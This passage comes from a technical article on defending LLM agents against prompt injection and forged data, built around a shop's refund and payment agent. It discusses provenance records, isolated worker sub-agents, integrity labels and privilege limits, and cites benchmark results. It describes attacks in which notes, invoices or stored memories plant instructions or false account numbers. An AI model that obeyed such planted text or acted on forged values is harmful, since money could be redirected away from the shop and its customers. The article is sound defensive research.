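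The systems that allowed 22% to 25% of attacks are too close to rank on a test of 108 attacks. The system with ordinary data rules, a version of a design called CaMeL, had a bug that removed the "untrusted" label when the separate model extracted a value. Without the bug, such rules would probably allow fewer than the 23.1% of attacks recorded here.

Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 35 ordinary tasks (36.5%), compared with 83 (86.5%) when it had no added defence. The agent completed far more tasks with two milder defences, 83.3% with random codes and 81.4% with rules on what each tool will accept, but more than a fifth of attacks still succeeded with either.

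The gap between the two kinds of attack may be smaller in practice than in these figures. The instruction injections came from a public benchmark, so developers may have trained their models to resist similar ones, while the data injections were new. The models are also about a year old. Still, the study shows that resistance to injected instructions doesn't by itself protect an agent from forged data.

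### Provenance outside the model's text

The shop could write "from a customer, do not trust" beside the note, but a customer could write "from the manager" inside it. The harness can avoid this contest by recording provenance in its own storage, where no text in the context can change it. For the customer's note, the record might be:

```json
{"item": "v17", "source": "orders.customer_note", "writer": "customer",
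 "read_at": "2026-12-03T10:14Z", "trusted": false,
 "expires": "when the refund is closed"}
```

The model may receive a copy, but the refund tool checks the original.

A value's source is harder to track once the agent starts using the value. Suppose the model reads a note and an order record, then puts an account number in a tool request. The harness can't determine from the number alone whether it came from the note or the order record. One solution is to have the model refer to stored values by name, such as "v17", and have the harness insert the actual values. Another is to treat everything the model writes after reading any untrusted text as untrusted. This is simpler, but it soon marks almost everything as untrusted.

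Derived text should inherit the restrictions of its sources. A summary of a customer's email is still based on what the customer wrote, even if the shop's own model wrote the summary. Compaction may merge the manager's rules and a stranger's email into one paragraph, and the whole paragraph would then be untrusted. A harness can avoid this by pinning the rules and summarising outside material separately.

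### Separating metadata from outside content

If the model has to read generated fields and free text together, the harness can use the random-code defence to make the generated fields hard to imitate. It adds a fresh random code to each field name and tells the model to trust only fields with that code. An outsider who wrote to the record earlier can't know the code. When Choi and colleagues tested models alone on JSON data, the defence reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 3%, with little or no loss of accuracy for most models.

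With the full agent, 28.7% of attacks still succeeded. Most of the successful attacks added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a set of transactions to total. The agent never looked for a particular field name, so the missing code didn't stop it from including the entry. Using ordinary code to count or total the entries would avoid this, because code doesn't treat part of a note as a separate record.

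Removing punctuation from free text also reduced successful attacks on JSON to 3% or less. But it damaged web addresses, file paths and other legitimate content, and accuracy without an attack fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

### Reading untrusted text in isolation

The main agent doesn't have to read the free text at all. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, give each tool result to a temporary sub-agent, called a worker:

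1. As in the field-selection procedure described earlier, the main agent lists the fields it wants and their types before the tool runs.
2. The harness runs the tool and gives the result to the worker, which doesn't receive the user's request or the main agent's history.
3. The worker extracts the fields. If it wants to use another tool that could change something, a separate model checks the proposed call without seeing the tool result.
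4. The main agent accepts the answer only if it is valid JSON. The harness discards the worker's context.

If the check in step 3 fails, the system removes any text in the tool result that looks like instructions and tries again. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
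| Isolation only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| Checks and cleaning, no isolation | 62.5% | 8.6% |
| Full system | 64.4% | 0.8% |

Isolation alone removed most of the successful attacks, which supports the idea that keeping untrusted text out of the main context improves security. It also lowered task completion by about 7 percentage points, but adding the checks and cleaning reversed this drop. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones resist these attacks much better without added defenses, so the benefit in percentage points would now be smaller.

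Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a returned text field can still contain what the attacker wrote. If the main agent asks for an account number and the email contains a false one, the worker may correctly extract the false number. Narrower fields leave less room for an attack. A true-or-false field, for example, can't carry an instruction, though its value can still be wrong.

### Limits on consequential tools

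No method reliably keeps hostile text from affecting the model, so the shop also has to limit what a misled agent can do. For example, the refund tool could accept only an order number from the model and look up the order's total and original card in the shop's database. A false account number in a customer's note then couldn't change where the refund goes.

David C recommends a general rule that came from an online discussion between two developers. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that has read a stranger's email could then do only what the shop would let that stranger do. The rule is simple but strict, since an agent that reads customers' messages could no longer issue refunds. The shop would need a separate agent to issue them, and that agent should receive only checked values.

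The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible. It warns against checking a permission only when the agent starts, because an attacker may later exploit an approval that should have expired. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A shop that followed this advice might let the agent issue small refunds and leave large ones to staff.

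OWASP's guidance has moved in the same direction. Prompt injection is still first in its 2026 list of risks for LLM applications, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what it can do. Another contributor says expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly on the third-ranked risk, "Excessive Agency", which means giving an agent more power than its job requires. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which covers enforcing such limits while an agent runs.

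### An invoice on Monday and a payment on Tuesday

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, combine several of these defences in a system for agents that store results between requests. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and store its details. An attacker has placed a false payment account and a malicious instruction in the invoice. On Tuesday the user writes "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The instruction could change what the agent decides to do, and the false account could redirect the money even if the agent does exactly what the user asked.

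SPA handles Tuesday's request in five steps:

1. The harness gives a planning model the request, the available tools and a description of each stored result, such as "Acme invoice, fetched on Monday". It withholds the invoice itself.
2. The planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can contain only six kinds of step, such as retrieving a stored result, using a tool or choosing between two branches.
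3. Ordinary code checks the plan, working out how trustworthy and how confidential each value in it will be.
4. If the plan passes, another program runs it exactly as written. A separate model with no tools reads any free text.
5. The harness stores the results with their labels for later requests.

The planning model never reads the invoice, so the instruction can't alter the plan. The labels deal with the false account. Each value has a confidentiality level *c* and an integrity level *i*, which indicates how far the system trusts its source. When a value depends on two others, it takes the higher confidentiality and the lower integrity (assuming that the levels form a single scale):

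(*c*₁, *i*₁) combined with (*c*₂, *i*₂) = (max(*c*₁, *c*₂), min(*i*₁, *i*₂))

Suppose the user's request has integrity 1, the invoice has integrity 0, and the payment tool requires 1. The payment depends on both, so its integrity is min(1, 0) = 0, and the checker rejects the plan. The payment also depends on the invoice if the plan pays a fixed amount but does so only when the invoice is marked as overdue, so its integrity is still 0. The planning model gets no second attempt, because it might keep revising an unsafe plan until a version passed.

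Confidentiality works in the opposite direction. A tool that sends messages to the public can't receive a private value, even if the value comes from a trusted source.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version they made by splitting each of its 97 tasks into several requests. They used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model.

| Tasks | Labels | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
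|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Planning before reading already stopped nearly all of these attacks, leaving few for the labels to prevent. With single requests, the labels stopped the four attacks that had still succeeded in 949 attack runs. With several requests, the 0.2% includes two runs in which SPA had rejected the plan, so the benchmark may have counted them wrongly.

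The test also provides little evidence about attacks like the one in the invoice. Even when the researchers turned the labels off and showed stored values to the planning model, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks mostly tried to inject instructions through tool results and only weakly tested the delayed effects of stored text. The main argument for the labels is therefore the rule itself, which blocks the false account as long as someone has set the labels and the tool's requirements correctly.

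The drawback is better established. With labels on, the checker rejected about 53% of plans for single requests and 45% of plans for several requests, usually because a plan passed outside data to a tool that required trusted data. Many legitimate jobs do this, including paying a genuine invoice.

Hiding stored values caused much less trouble. When an earlier step had saved the result that a later request needed, the later plan retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without labels and 89.9% with them. If cases where the earlier step never saved the result also count as failures, the figures fall to 80.1% and 73.4%. So an agent can often decide which stored result it needs from a description alone. The researchers also tried hiding the installed tools' descriptions from the planning model, since an attacker might have written those too. The system then often failed to match the plan to a real tool,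 and completed only 14.1% of single-request tasks even without labels.

### Less untrusted text, kept for less time

Ordinary hygiene leaves fewer places for an attack to enter. The admission test excluded the customer's note from the refund agent's record because the parcel had arrived. If the harness leaves the note out, the note can't influence the refund, whether it contains a delivery request or an attack.

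Removing text sooner may help too. Wen and colleagues measured how the success rate of prompt injections against an undefended agent depended on when the injected text first appeared.

| Length of task | Arrived in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 15.9% | 0% | | |
| 3 rounds | 40.3% | 35.0% | 0% | |
| 4 rounds | 60.5% | 15.4% | 5.9% | 0% |

They attribute the pattern to persistence, since early text stays in the model's input at every later step. But the agent also has little opportunity to act on an instruction that arrives in the last round, and different rounds involve different tools and tasks. A test of persistence alone would have to insert the same text at the same point in every run, then remove it after one call in half of them.

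Expiry dates apply the same idea to memories. If the harness deletes notes based on a customer's messages when the claim closes, the false statement about photos won't be in memory next month. The harness must also delete summaries and other notes based on the same message, or the statement may survive in one of them. Expiry doesn't stop an attack that succeeds on the first call, and it removes useful preferences, such as where the customer likes parcels left. The shop could keep preferences that affect only delivery and expire anything that would relax a check on payments.

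A harness that clears context for security reasons should pin the rules first, or compaction may remove a rule and leave the hostile text.

### One necessary false record

None of this helps when the agent needs a record that is false. Suppose the shop's agent has to pay Acme and receives a short, current invoice, with every field explained and its sender recorded. The invoice passes the admission test, but the account number on it belongs to a thief. Without the invoice, the agent couldn't make the payment, and shortening the rest of the context wouldn't correct the number. Provenance can show who could have written the number, but not whether it is correct.

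Girrens and Wang suggest raising a value's integrity only after an explicit check. The shop could compare the account number with the one an employee confirmed when Acme became a supplier. If the numbers match, code marks the value as trusted and allows the payment. If they differ, a person phones Acme on a number already in the shop's records, not one from the invoice. The check works only if the attacker can't also change those records.

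Some facts have no independent source. A customer who wants a refund for a broken cup supplies the only photo of it, and the photo may show someone else's cup. The agent has to accept some evidence of this kind to do its job. The shop could pay claims of up to $20 based on a photo alone, limit how many of these each customer can make in a year, and ask for the cup back before paying larger claims.
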